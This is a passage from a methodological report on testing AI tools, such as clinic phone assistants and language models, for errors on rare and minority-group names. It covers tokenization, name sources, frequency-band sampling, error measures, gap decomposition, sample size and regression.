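Nayeem and Rafiei next tested whether the split can be detected inside the model. They built 200 pairs of matched names. One name in each pair was a single token in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B, while the other was two or three tokens in all three models. Both names came from the same racial and gender group and were similar in length and in how many people have them. They used half of the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to take it.

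Each prompt described a fellowship applicant, a job applicant, a patient or a borrower, and ended "In one adjective, [name] seems". The researchers calculated the probabilities of various adjectives from an intermediate layer, rather than using the model's answer, and combined these probabilities into a score. A higher score meant more promise, competence or trustworthiness, except in the clinical task, where it meant more concern about the patient. The table gives the average score of the single-token names minus that of the split names.

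| Model | Fellowship | Hiring | Clinical concern | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.366 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.051 |

The paper emphasizes that the averages are positive for all four tasks, but most of each average comes from Qwen, which accounts for 93% of the total in the fellowship task. Llama's differences are also positive but far smaller. Ministral's lending result is negative (95% confidence interval −0.004 to −0.002), which is tiny but unlikely to be due to chance.

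The signs of the differences also depend on which layer of the model is measured. When the researchers extended the test to eight models, they chose a new layer for some of them and a new list of adjectives. Ministral's lending difference became positive (0.024) and its clinical difference became negative (−0.033). Qwen's lending difference fell from 0.154 to −0.070, though the new figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

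The pattern changed again at the output, where the model assigns the probabilities that determine its next word. This result matters more because the output is closest to what a user would read. Averaged over the three models, the fellowship difference was no longer clearly different from zero. The hiring difference reversed to −0.100 and the clinical one to −0.213, while lending stayed positive at 0.081. The split names therefore came out as more competent in hiring, the opposite of the result at the intermediate layer.

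A further experiment showed that a large enough difference in these internal scores can influence a model's decision. The researchers pushed the internal representations of two names in opposite directions, for example toward and away from competence, and then had the model choose between the two people. The choice shifted as expected in at least 195 of 200 pairs in every model. But the researchers chose the size of the push, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary split has the same effect.

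### Whether the split itself does the harm

Nayeem and Rafiei had no counts from the training text, so they do not claim that the split causes the differences. Choosing pairs of names that have the same number of bearers but are split differently tends to select names that also differ in how often the model saw them in training. If the tokenizer keeps one name whole and splits the other, the whole name probably occurs more often in text, because tokenizers make single tokens from frequent strings.

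Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, separated the effect of splitting a string from the effect of its frequency. Byte-pair encoding adds strings to the vocabulary in a definite order and stops at an arbitrary point. If the vocabulary has room for 32,000 merges, the 31,990th and 32,010th strings are about equally common, but only the first is a token. A sudden drop in the probability the model assigns to strings just past the cutoff must therefore come from the split, not from frequency. Being a single token made a string about 17 times as probable in a model with 57 million parameters, and about 2.7 times as probable in one with 850 million.

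This is the best causal evidence available, and it concerns the prior. In the earlier phone-line example, the prior favored the common name C over the rare name R by 500 to 1. Suppose those odds reflected frequency alone, and that C is one token while R is split. If this difference in tokenization multiplied the odds by 2.7, they would rise to 1,350 to 1. On the clear line, where the sound favored R by 2,000 to 1, R would still win, but by about 1.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If it multiplied the odds by 17, R would lose even on the clear line.

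We can't apply these factors directly to current tools, because Lesci and colleagues trained small English-only models and studied all kinds of strings, not just names. The effect was smaller in the 340-million-parameter model than in the smallest one, but it hardly shrank further at 850 million, and it did not shrink as training went on. It may persist in much larger models, but we can't tell from this study how large it would be.

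Models seem to have much less trouble reading a split string than writing one. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the words in ordinary test questions into different tokens from the usual ones, which changes the split without changing how familiar the words are. Across 20 benchmarks, the post-trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93% of its normal performance with random splits and 91% when every character was its own token. Llama-3.1-8B kept 88% and 79%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73% and 62%.

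The test by Zheng and colleagues is much harsher than anything a rare name undergoes. They re-split the whole question in ways that did not appear in the models' training, whereas Emilee is always split into the same two tokens. Finer splits even helped with spelling, as Llama's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when it received words one character at a time. However, models without post-training handled the new splits badly and produced garbled words such as "haviin".

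A plausible explanation for this tolerance is that models combine the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) found that this happened early in all twelve models it examined. In those that use the now common "rotary" method of encoding word order, it happened within the first one to five layers. But a model can combine "Emi" and "lee" correctly and still have learned very little about the name Emilee.

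In the fill-in-the-blank test by Bhetwal and colleagues, the popular names that the models tended to favor had about the same number of tokens as the others. This suggests that familiarity matters more than how a name is split, but the evidence is weak. All the names came from lists of the 500 most popular in the 1980s or 2010s, and such lists contain few names that a tokenizer would cut into many pieces.

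Splitting a name into several tokens probably makes it harder for a model to write but, after post-training, only slightly harder to read. Having few examples of the name in training probably does more harm than the split, particularly when the task requires facts about the person. None of these studies measured how error rates for misspelling, missing or confusing names vary with token count, so this explanation remains a hypothesis to test.

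### Name-substitution tests with unequal token counts

A name-substitution test changes only the name in an input, but the new name may split into a different number of tokens. Suppose a tester compares 50 white men's names with 50 Black women's names and finds more errors on the latter. In Nayeem and Rafiei's sample, 65% of white men's names were a single token for at least one tokenizer, compared with 12% of Black women's names. Two lists drawn at random from these groups will therefore usually differ in token count, and probably in name frequency. The tester can report that the tool does worse on the Black women's names, but can't yet conclude that the tool is responding to race or gender.

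Nayeem and Rafiei recommend running every name through the relevant tokenizer, then either balancing the lists or reporting single-token and split names separately. Balancing can hide the problem the test was meant to find. If a tool misspells Black women's names more often because the tokenizer splits them, those women still get misspelled records. The unadjusted gap measures the difference in the service people receive, and the gap between names with equal token counts helps explain it. An and Rudinger similarly note that even if tokenization were the main cause of unequal treatment, knowing this would not make the treatment fair, though it might suggest a technical fix.

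A list of names balanced by token count is balanced only for one tokenizer. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the name Nancy may go from one token to two, so the tester has to count again. The tester should count the tokens in each name exactly as it reaches the model, since a name in capitals or at the start of a line may split differently. Some tools also combine a speech recognizer with a separate language model, each with its own tokenizer, and the supplier may not disclose either tokenizer.

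With an open model, the tester can check the effect of the split using Zheng and colleagues' method. The tester feeds the model "Emily" as one token, then as "Emi" and "ly", and compares the errors. The name and its frequency are the same both times, so any difference comes from the split. This works only for names in the input, such as a typed name that the model has to copy or redact. In transcription, the model generates the tokens itself, and the evidence that splitting has an effect is stronger there.

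## Choosing what to test and building the set of names

Before building a list of names, the tester needs to list what the tool does with them. For example, a clinic's telephone assistant transcribes the caller's name, finds the patient's record, reads referral letters and copies the name into replies. It also hides names in transcripts kept for staff training and suggests how soon a doctor should call back. A misheard surname can cause errors in every later step, so the tester should save the output of each step as well as the final result.

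| Step | Correct result | If only the name changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hear a name | The caller's own spelling | Only the name in the transcript should change |
| Read or copy a name | The exact string, with its accents and hyphens | Only the name in the text should change |
| Detect a name | The whole name and no other word | The tool should hide the same places in the text |
| Look up a name | The right record, or a question if several fit | The record should change |
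| Judge a case | A decision that ignores the name | Nothing should change |

The tester has to define the correct result before running anything, because it is tempting to forgive small errors afterwards. This includes deciding whether "Zoe" counts as correct for Zoë. If a caller says "Carolyn" without spelling it, the tool can't rule out Karolyn, so the correct result is to ask for the spelling or check the patient list. A tester who scores only the final spelling will credit the tool for guessing the more common one.

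Lookups also need a rule for people who share a name. In one experiment in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, an AI agent checked whether names had been matched to the right English equivalents. It mostly declined to judge obscure entities and shared names, which no method could have linked reliably from the information provided. When it did judge, its few disagreements with the answer key mostly involved namesakes, such as two villages with the same name, where it should have declined. A test that marks every refusal as a failure would penalize a model for correctly declining in such cases.

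### When a different name should get the same answer

An (2025), in *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, follows the principle that predictions should stay the same when a name substitution preserves the meaning of the text. Some substitutions change the meaning, as in An and Rudinger's example of a question about a birth year, where the right answer is 1723 for the economist Adam Smith and 1894 for the singer Bessie Smith. For factual questions and record lookups, the tester therefore needs the right answer for each name and compares error rates instead of outputs. The same applies to transcription, where the output should change with the name and only its accuracy should stay constant.

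A swap can also change the meaning by accident. A letter may repeat the patient's name in a signature or an email address, call the patient "she", or mention a mother in Seoul. If the tester changes the name but leaves details that conflict with it, the tool may be reacting to the contradiction.

When a model is asked for a judgment, the format of the question can affect the result as much as the name does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the replication's 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple testing, while switching between rating and ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones. If the clinic's tool scores patients one at a time, the test should also score them one at a time.

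### Sources of names and what they omit

Four American sources cover most needs. The Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names* describes the agency's counts of baby names, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* gives counts for the whole population. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) uses names from the voter files of six Southern states, and *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) uses names from mortgage applications.

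| Source | Names | Group information | Rarest names included | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby names | First names, by year of birth | Sex | 5 births | People born abroad |
| 2020 Census | About 53,600 first and 156,600 last names | Race or ethnicity, and sex for first names | 100 people | People with rarer names |
| Voter files | 136,000 first and 338,000 last names | Race or ethnicity | 25 records | Children, noncitizens and unregistered adults |
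| Mortgage applications | 4,250 first names | Race or ethnicity | 30 applicants, or 15 if all are in one group | People who don't apply for mortgages |

A recent year's baby-name list is better suited to testing a school's enrollment form than a pension helpline. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026) reports little overlap between the popular names of babies born in 2020 and those in the whole population.

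The census files cover about 90% of the population, but coverage varies by race. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found that 16% to 18% of Asian voters in Florida and North Carolina had a surname missing from the census file, compared with 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters and 6% to 11% of white voters. A test that draws names only from this file therefore misses many of the people it most needs to cover.

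The voter-file list includes rarer names, but its counts can overstate how many people have each name. Rosenman and colleagues combined seven files per state, so they counted a person seven times if they stayed registered throughout. About 43% of the first names on the list have between 25 and 49 records, which could mean as few as four to seven people, too few to say much about which group a name is associated with. The mortgage list leaves out rarer names. Only 4,250 of the 91,526 different first names in the applications were common enough to include. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* also found that the mortgage list overrepresents white and Asian people and underrepresents Black and Hispanic people compared with the census.

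Cleaning removes much of what a test of exact copying needs. The baby-name, voter and mortgage lists all omit hyphens and spaces, so Garcia-Martinez becomes GARCIAMARTINEZ in the mortgage data. Patients don't write the name that way, and a tokenizer may split it quite differently from the real name. Rosenman and colleagues dropped first names and surnames containing characters outside the basic Latin set, and Tzioumis dropped one-letter names, which excludes the Korean surname O. People who have only one name don't fit into lists of first and last names. The tester has to restore the punctuation and add the missing names by hand.

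Small groups and chosen names need separate attention too. The voter-file list puts Native Americans in an "Other" category, and An and Rudinger found no first name in it whose bearers are mostly American Indian or Alaska Native. Baby-name records don't capture the names that transgender people, immigrants and others later choose for themselves.

These lists give names from other scripts only in Latin letters, and *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* warns that transliteration loses significant information. If the tool accepts Arabic or Chinese script, the tester should collect names in that script from people who use it. The tester should also include several spellings of romanized names, such as Mohammed and Muhammad.

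Outside the United States, testers usually start with national registries, but these don't all count the same thing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* used cumulative counts for Spain, births in 2020 for France and a 2023 list for Berlin. Many registries publish no ethnic breakdown, so testers may have to group names by language of origin.

### Why a label belongs to a name

A label such as "Black-associated" describes a name, not the person who has it, and many members of a group don't have names with that group's label. Tzioumis checked the mortgage list against 20,000 other applicants and found that most Black applicants had first names with a Black share below 20%. So a test built on strongly Black-associated names uses names that most Black people don't have. It may show that the tool does worse on those names, but a claim about Black callers would need data from callers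 who stated their own race.

Labels are also less reliable for some groups than others. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* cites a study of nearly 20,000 social scientists in which name-based tools mislabeled 55% to 75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, compared with under 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. Surnames can be especially misleading for women, because many take a husband's name. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) tries to correct for this by looking for maiden names among the middle names in voter records.

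Using only names with a clear label makes the groups more distinct but the sample less representative. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that setting a minimum confidence for gender labels disproportionately excluded people from Asian countries. The tester should keep some unlabeled names in the set because, although they can't be used to compare groups, they are just as useful as labeled names for testing whether rare names get worse results.

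### Estimating frequency when the training text is secret

The best substitute for the training text is usually an open corpus, a large body of text anyone can search, such as the web crawl C4. The main risk is that the supplier's text has a different mix of languages, sources and repeated pages. Raw counts also include other uses of the same string, such as the ordinary words "grace" and "will" in counts for the names Grace and Will. Counting only capitalized uses in mid-sentence helps, as does reading a sample of the hits.

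Search engine hit counts are an easy but poor way to estimate how often a name appears in a model's training data. They are approximate, can change from day to day, and may combine different spellings. They also count pages rather than occurrences, and include pages written after training ended. They can distinguish a surname with 200 hits from one with two million, but shouldn't be used to rank two surnames with similar counts.

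The number of tokens in a name, which can be counted with the supplier's tokenizer if it is public, is only a rough guide to how rare the name is. In An and Rudinger's counts from Wikipedia and a collection of books, names of two or more tokens all had similarly low frequencies, so token count hardly separates rare names from very rare ones. Using token count to measure frequency would also make it impossible to tell the effect of rarity from the effect of splitting a name into tokens.

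The number of people with a name is often the easiest figure to get, but it only approximates how often the name appears in text. A sensible approach is to group names into wide bands by number of bearers, group them again by corpus count, and check whether the results hold under both groupings. The bands should be wide so that moderate errors in the counts put few names in the wrong band.

### Sampling across frequency bands

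A small fraction of names covers most people. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* cites a study of 100 years of first names in Israel's population registry, in which names that occurred more than 100 times made up 2.93% of all names but covered 91% of people. Sampling at random from a list of names would therefore produce almost entirely rare names, while sampling people at random would produce few of them. The solution is to draw a fixed number of names from each frequency band in each group, then weight the results by the number of users in each band.

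The bands need the same cutoffs for every group. If the tester took the rarest third of each group's names instead, "rare" would mean a different frequency range for each group, and part of the effect of rarity would disappear from the comparison.

The grid below is for surnames on a clinic's telephone line. Each cell gives the number of names to test, followed by the percentage of that group's callers whose surnames are in the band. (The numbers are invented, though the bottom row is in line with Dasanaike and Imai's findings.)

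| Bearers in the 2020 Census | White-associated | Black-associated | Hispanic-associated | Asian-associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 or more | 30 (45%) | 11 (50%) | 30 (68%) | 14 (42%) |
| 1,000 to 19,999 | 30 (35%) | 30 (35%) | 30 (15%) | 30 (27%) |
| 100 to 999 | 30 (12%) | 30 (9%) | 30 (6%) | 30 (14%) |
| Not on the list | 30 (8%) | 18 (6%) | 30 (11%) | 30 (17%) |

Suppose the tool's error rates on the Asian-associated names are 2%, 4%, 10% and 20% from the top row to the bottom. The average over the 104 names tested is about 10%, but weighted by callers it is 6.7%, which is the error rate these callers actually get. The weights should come from the clinic's own patients. The clinic can calculate them by comparing its patient list with the census file on its own computers and keeping only the totals. If it has many Somali patients, the grid needs a column for Somali names, because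 a national sample would include very few of them.

Some cells will have too few suitable names. An and Rudinger found only seven Asian-associated men's names that BERT split into three tokens. Reporting a short cell is better than filling it with names that don't belong. The number of names each cell needs depends on the size of the gap the test has to detect, but even a small test needs several per cell. *AgentFairBench* (2026) used 30 names, five for each combination of race and gender, and reran its analysis with each name left out in turn to check that no single name was responsible for a result.

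### Matching names to find the cause

The grid measures the service that callers receive, but finding the cause of a gap requires matched names. The tester can study rarity by pairing a common name with a rare one from the same group that is similar in length and token count. Studying the effect of group requires pairs of names from different groups that are similar in length, token count and frequency.

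Nayeem and Rafiei give the formula they used to choose their matched pairs. Lower scores mean closer matches:

Score = |difference in log count| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in race share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

The race share is the proportion of a name's bearers who belong to its main racial or ethnic group, and the gender share is the equivalent for gender. Suppose one name has 3,000 bearers, five letters and a race share of 0.90, and another has 2,000 bearers, six letters and a race share of 0.80. If their gender shares are equal and their first letters differ, the score is 0.41 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.06, using natural logarithms. One extra letter counts as much as having 28% more bearers. That weighting is a judgment, and someone testing speech recognition might reasonably count syllables instead of letters.

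To study rarity, the tester would drop the count from the score and choose names whose counts differ widely. Nayeem and Rafiei formed their pairs without looking at any model's responses. This rule is worth copying because it prevents the tester from picking names that produce the expected result.

### Recordings, documents and privacy

Synthetic speech lets the tester put every name into the same sentence, voice and background noise. But the speech generator may mispronounce a rare name. If it pronounces Siobhan as "see-oh-ban", the test will count the generator's mistake as a recognition error, so someone who knows the name should listen to each clip. Real callers hesitate, use bad lines and have accents, and accents tend to correlate with names. To separate the effects of accent and name, each volunteer can read several other people's names as well as their own. A practical compromise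 is to use synthetic speech for the whole grid and real recordings for a few names from each cell. If the results differ, those from the real recordings are more reliable.

A language model can write realistic test letters, but it should not choose the names in them. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, none of the models' five most frequent names was among the five most popular registered names in English, Spanish or German. In French, the two lists shared only Leo, which made up 16.6% of the models' names and 0.7% of the registered ones. The tester should have the model leave a blank for each name, then fill the blanks from the grid. Generated letters are also cleaner than real ones, so the tester should use a printer, a pen and a scanner to make some of them messier before the tool reads them.

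Using invented patients avoids most privacy problems. The census tables list first and last names separately, so the tester can combine them and add made-up birth dates and telephone numbers reserved for fiction. Some combinations will match a real person's name by chance, but the other details won't be theirs.

This doesn't work for the rarest names, because public lists leave them out, largely to protect privacy. A surname that only one family has can identify that family. To include such names, the clinic can recruit volunteers, or run the test on patient records inside its own systems if its privacy rules allow, and publish only totals for each band. Before sending any names to the supplier, it should get the supplier's written promise not to keep them or train on them. Otherwise the next version of the tool may do well on the test only because its model has already seen the names.

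## Measuring the gap and separating rarity from group

In the invented example from the start of the report, a clinic's telephone tool gets 2% of common names wrong and 12% of rare ones. Here we change only the error rate for rare names, to 10%. Rare names still belong to 20% of callers in group A and 60% in group B.

- Group A's error rate: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%
- Group B's error rate: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%

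The gap is 3.2 percentage points, and all of it comes from the mix of common and rare names. A tester who sees only the two totals can't know this, because the tool could produce the same totals by doing worse on group B's names at every level of frequency. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs a clear measure of error, enough names, and a way to divide the gap into parts.

### What each measure hides

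| Measure | Calculation | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Names output exactly right ÷ names tested | Whether a wrong name is one letter off or unrecognizable |
| Character error rate | Wrong, missing and added characters ÷ characters in the correct names | How many people got a wrong name |
| Recall | Names found ÷ names present | Ordinary words marked as names |
| False alarm rate | Other words marked as names ÷ all other words | Names the tool missed |
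| Gap | Group B's error rate − group A's | How high both rates are |
| Ratio of error rates | Group B's error rate ÷ group A's | How many extra errors people face |
| Worst group's error | The highest error rate in any group | How everyone else fares |

Exact match suits patient records, where one wrong letter can lose the file. Character error rate is more useful to a developer checking whether a tool is improving, but it can mislead when comparing groups. Writing "Lowinger" for Loewinger is one error in nine letters, or 11%, while writing "Wong" for Wang is one in four, or 25%. Both callers have a wrong record, yet the tool appears to do more than twice as badly on the shorter name. The average can also hide how many people have a wrong record. If ten names of ten letters each have one wrong letter, the character error rate is 10% and no name is right. The rate is also 10% if one name is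 completely wrong and the other nine are correct.

A redaction tool's recall means little unless false alarms are measured too, since a tool that hid every word would have perfect recall. The false alarm rate depends heavily on the denominator. If a 1,000-word document contains 20 one-word names and the tool hides 19 of them plus 10 other words, it has hidden only 1% of the other words, but 34% of the words it hid were not names. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), a guide to choosing fairness measures, recommends comparing misses between groups when a miss causes the harm, and false alarms when a false alarm does. Recall should come first in redaction because a missed name exposes a patient. False alarms would matter more in a tool that flags callers as possible impostors.

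The ratio between the groups, unlike the gap, depends on whether it counts failures or successes. Group B's names fail 1.9 times as often as group A's (6.8 ÷ 3.6), but they succeed 97% as often (93.2 ÷ 96.4), and a supplier could truthfully report either figure. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, a study of medical statistics, shows that this choice can lead to different conclusions. The gap is 3.2 points whether it is calculated from failures or successes.

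The gap and the ratio can move in opposite directions, as Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) point out in *Measuring health disparities* for disease rates that rise or fall in both groups at once. Suppose an update cuts group A's error rate to 1.2% and group B's to 3.0%. The gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.8, while the ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.5. Group B's callers are better off, so the gap describes the change better in this case. Printing both error rates lets readers calculate either measure.

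The worst group's error is a useful measure because a developer can't improve it by making the tool worse for everyone else. But picking the highest of several noisy figures exaggerates the problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that sampling noise inflates common summaries of how much performance varies between groups, including the largest difference. If four groups all have a true error rate of 5% and the tester tries 120 names from each, the worst group's error rate will appear to be about 7% on average, and the gap between the best and worst groups will appear to be about 4 points.

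### Dividing the gap into two parts

Now suppose the tool gets 14% of group B's rare names wrong instead of 10%, and everything else stays the same. Group B's error rate rises to 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 14% = 9.2%, and the gap widens to 5.6 percentage points. To see how much of the gap comes from the mix of names, the tester applies one group's error rates for common and rare names to the other group's mix.

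| | With group A's error rates (2% and 10%) | With group B's error rates (2% and 14%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's mix (80% common) | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Group B's mix (40% common) | 6.8% | 9.2% |

Switching from group A's mix to group B's adds 3.2 points to group A's 3.6% error rate. Switching to group B's error rates as well adds another 2.4 points, which rarity does not explain. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) calls these parts the composition effect and the structure effect. Demographers call this cell-by-cell calculation a Kitagawa decomposition, and labor economists use a regression version, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay differences.

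The order of the two steps changes the result. If the tester switches the error rates first, the error rates add only 0.8 points and the mix adds 4.8, or 86% of the gap. If the tester switches the mix first, it accounts for 57%. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 1.6 points, which exist only because group B has both more rare names and worse results on them.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found that the choice of reference group can change the sign of a part as well as its percentage. They compared men's and women's deaths in intensive care, using 139 subsets of the data. With ordinary linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets, though the change was statistically significant in only two. With a modern pretrained model, a part changed sign in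 76 subsets, 19 of them significantly. They recommend always reporting the results with each group as the reference.

The sign could easily change for names. Redaction tools often miss common given names that are also ordinary English words. If group B had many such names, and its rare names were long and distinctive, the tool might do better on group B's rare names than on its common ones. Having more rare names would then seem to hurt group B when the effect is calculated with group A's error rates, but help it when calculated with group B's own.

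The 2.4 points are the most useful figure for deciding what to fix, because they are what group B's callers would gain if the tool handled their rare names as well as it handles group A's. Rarity doesn't explain this part of the gap, but group isn't necessarily the cause. Group B's rare names might be longer, less common in the training data of the speech generator that made the test clips, or rarer than group A's. If "rare" covers everything from one bearer to 20,000, group B's names could mostly fall near the bottom of that range, and rarity would then explain part of the 2.4 points. Narrower bands are a good check on this, provided that each still contains enough names.

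### How many names the test needs

A test should be large enough that it would probably detect a gap worth worrying about. The usual standard is 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result if the gap is real, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no gap. For one test per name and equal numbers in each group, the formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)²

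Here n is the number of names per group, p_A and p_B are the expected error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. For error rates of 3.6% and 6.8%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0347 + 0.0634) / 0.032², or about 750 names per group. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does the same calculation.

That is far more than the 30 names per cell in the grid for the clinic's telephone line. With 120 names per group and one test each, the tester could expect to detect only a gap of about 10 points or more, such as 3.6% against 13.6%. A small grid can still reveal severe failures, but it can't show that a tool is fair. If all 30 names in a cell come out right, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

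Finding the cause of the gap takes more names than detecting the gap. To detect the difference between 10% and 14% on rare names, the tester needs about 1,030 rare names from each group. Only a fifth of group A's callers have rare names, so a random sample of that group would have to include more than 5,000 people. This is another reason to draw a fixed number of names from each frequency band and weight the results afterwards.

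### Why five prompts with one name are not five tests

Testing 150 names in five sentences each gives 750 results, but less information than testing 750 different names. If the tool misspells Loewinger in one sentence, it will probably misspell it in the next, so the second result adds little. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that the usual error bars assume independent results, and that treating repeated answers to one question as separate questions violates this assumption. The same applies to repeated tests of one name.

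The standard correction is the design effect, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish and which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI testing:

Design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of prompts per name, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same name. A correlation of 0 means one result doesn't help predict the next, and a correlation of 1 means every prompt for a name gives the same result. With five prompts and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4. The tester needs 750 × 3.4 = 2,550 tests per group, which is 510 names with five prompts each.

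| Prompts per name | Names per group | Tests per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 750 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 510 | 2,550 |
| 20 | 465 | 9,300 |

The test needs at least 450 names, however many prompts the tester adds. Adding names therefore usually helps more than adding prompts, unless suitable names are hard to find, as they are for small groups. A pilot with a few dozen names will give a rough estimate of the correlation.

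Ignoring the correlation also makes a result look more certain than it is. With 510 names per group and five prompts each, treating all the tests as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.4 points around the gap of 3.2. Clustering by name, which treats each name's results as related, gives 1.0 to 5.4. When Miller compared the two methods on real benchmark results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard errors were 1.9 times as large as the unclustered ones on a set of math problems translated into several languages, and three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage.

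The bootstrap is a simple way to get a clustered interval. The tester draws names at random from the test set, with replacement, keeps all of each name's results together, and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps form the interval. The bootstrap also works for weighted averages, ratios and both parts of a decomposition. It becomes unreliable with very few names, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for formula-based clustered intervals. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

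These intervals apply to similar names as well as those in the test. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of items from accuracy on the wider population they represent, and estimates of the latter are less certain. A clinic needs the wider estimate because it will hear names that were not in the test. Similarly, if every name is tested in the same five sentences, the results may not hold for other sentences.

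### Regression with several factors

Two frequency bands and two groups make four cells, which a tester can compare by hand. Adding length, token count and background noise would produce dozens of cells, many of them nearly empty. A regression handles several factors at once by estimating how the chance of an error changes with each one while the others stay fixed:

log odds of an error = b₀ + b₁ × log frequency + b₂ × length + b₃ × token count + b₄ × group + b₅ × (group × log frequency) + name effect + sentence effect

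The name effect allows some names to be harder than their listed properties would predict, and it ensures that five tests of one name don't count as tests of five names. The sentence effect does the same for sentences. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model. Nayeem and Rafiei calculated their adjusted odds ratios for single-token names with a simpler regression that had no name or sentence effects.

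The term that multiplies group by frequency is easy to omit, but omitting it can be misleading. In the invented example, group B's rare names have an extra 4 points of error and its common names have none. With equal random samples from each group, a linear regression on rarity and group alone would give a single difference of about 1.4 points for group B, which is wrong for both kinds of name. Adding the term lets the regression recover all four error rates. The tester can then use the regression to predict group A's error rate with group B's mix of names, which gives 6.8% and the same division of the gap as before. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job postings, says more generally that a regression with a separate term for every cell would attribute nearly the same amount to composition as the cell-by-cell method.

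Because a recording can contain several word errors, Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, analyze word error rate by modeling the number of errors as a count rather than a yes-or-no outcome, with an effect for each speaker. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) uses this method to compare groups of speakers in a public set of recordings. A test in which volunteers read each other's names needs both a speaker effect and a name effect, because accent depends on the speaker and rarity depends on the name.

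Bhetwal and colleagues included both popularity and race in a regression of how five language models chose between two first names. All five models favored the more popular name. Three also favored white-associated names, while the other two leaned slightly against them. The effect of popularity was therefore more consistent in direction than that of race, although the study measured preference rather than accuracy and all five models were small. The order of the names had the largest effect. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the name listed first were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the one listed second, so a test that always listed one group first would have found a large bias caused by order rather than by the names.

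A regression can't separate factors that hardly vary independently. If nearly every name in group B is rare, long and split into several tokens, the estimates for frequency, length and token count will be very uncertain, and the estimate for group will depend on a few unusual names. Comparing names matched on these factors solves this more reliably than adding terms to the regression.

### Whether to adjust for frequency

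Suppose the supplier of the clinic's tool reports no gap after adjusting for name frequency. In the first version of the example, the report would be correct, but group B's callers would still get wrong records nearly twice as often as group A's. Fairness researchers disagree about what this adjustment achieves.

Raw gaps can be a poor guide to how well a model works, so there is a case for adjusting them. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups whose data differ. If one group has more patients whose illness is hard to predict, accuracy will be lower for that group however good the model is. They recommend comparing groups after controlling for such differences, alongside the raw comparison.

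This argument is less persuasive for names than for medical predictions. Nobody can know for certain which patients will fall ill, but a caller knows how to spell Loewinger and can tell the tool. Pfohl and colleagues also point out that a controlled comparison can't distinguish errors caused by the structure of the data from errors caused by a poor model, such as one trained on too few examples of a group. With rare names, too few examples is the main suspected cause, so controlling for frequency in the training text would hide much of the problem the test is meant to find.

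Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this kind of mistake included-variable bias. Their example is an American power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded most Black employees and had little to do with the work. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have made the disparity look smaller, because the requirement caused it. In 2.2 million police stops in New York, they also found that Black and Hispanic people were searched for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one. This difference was substantially larger than the one from a regression that controlled for every available variable.

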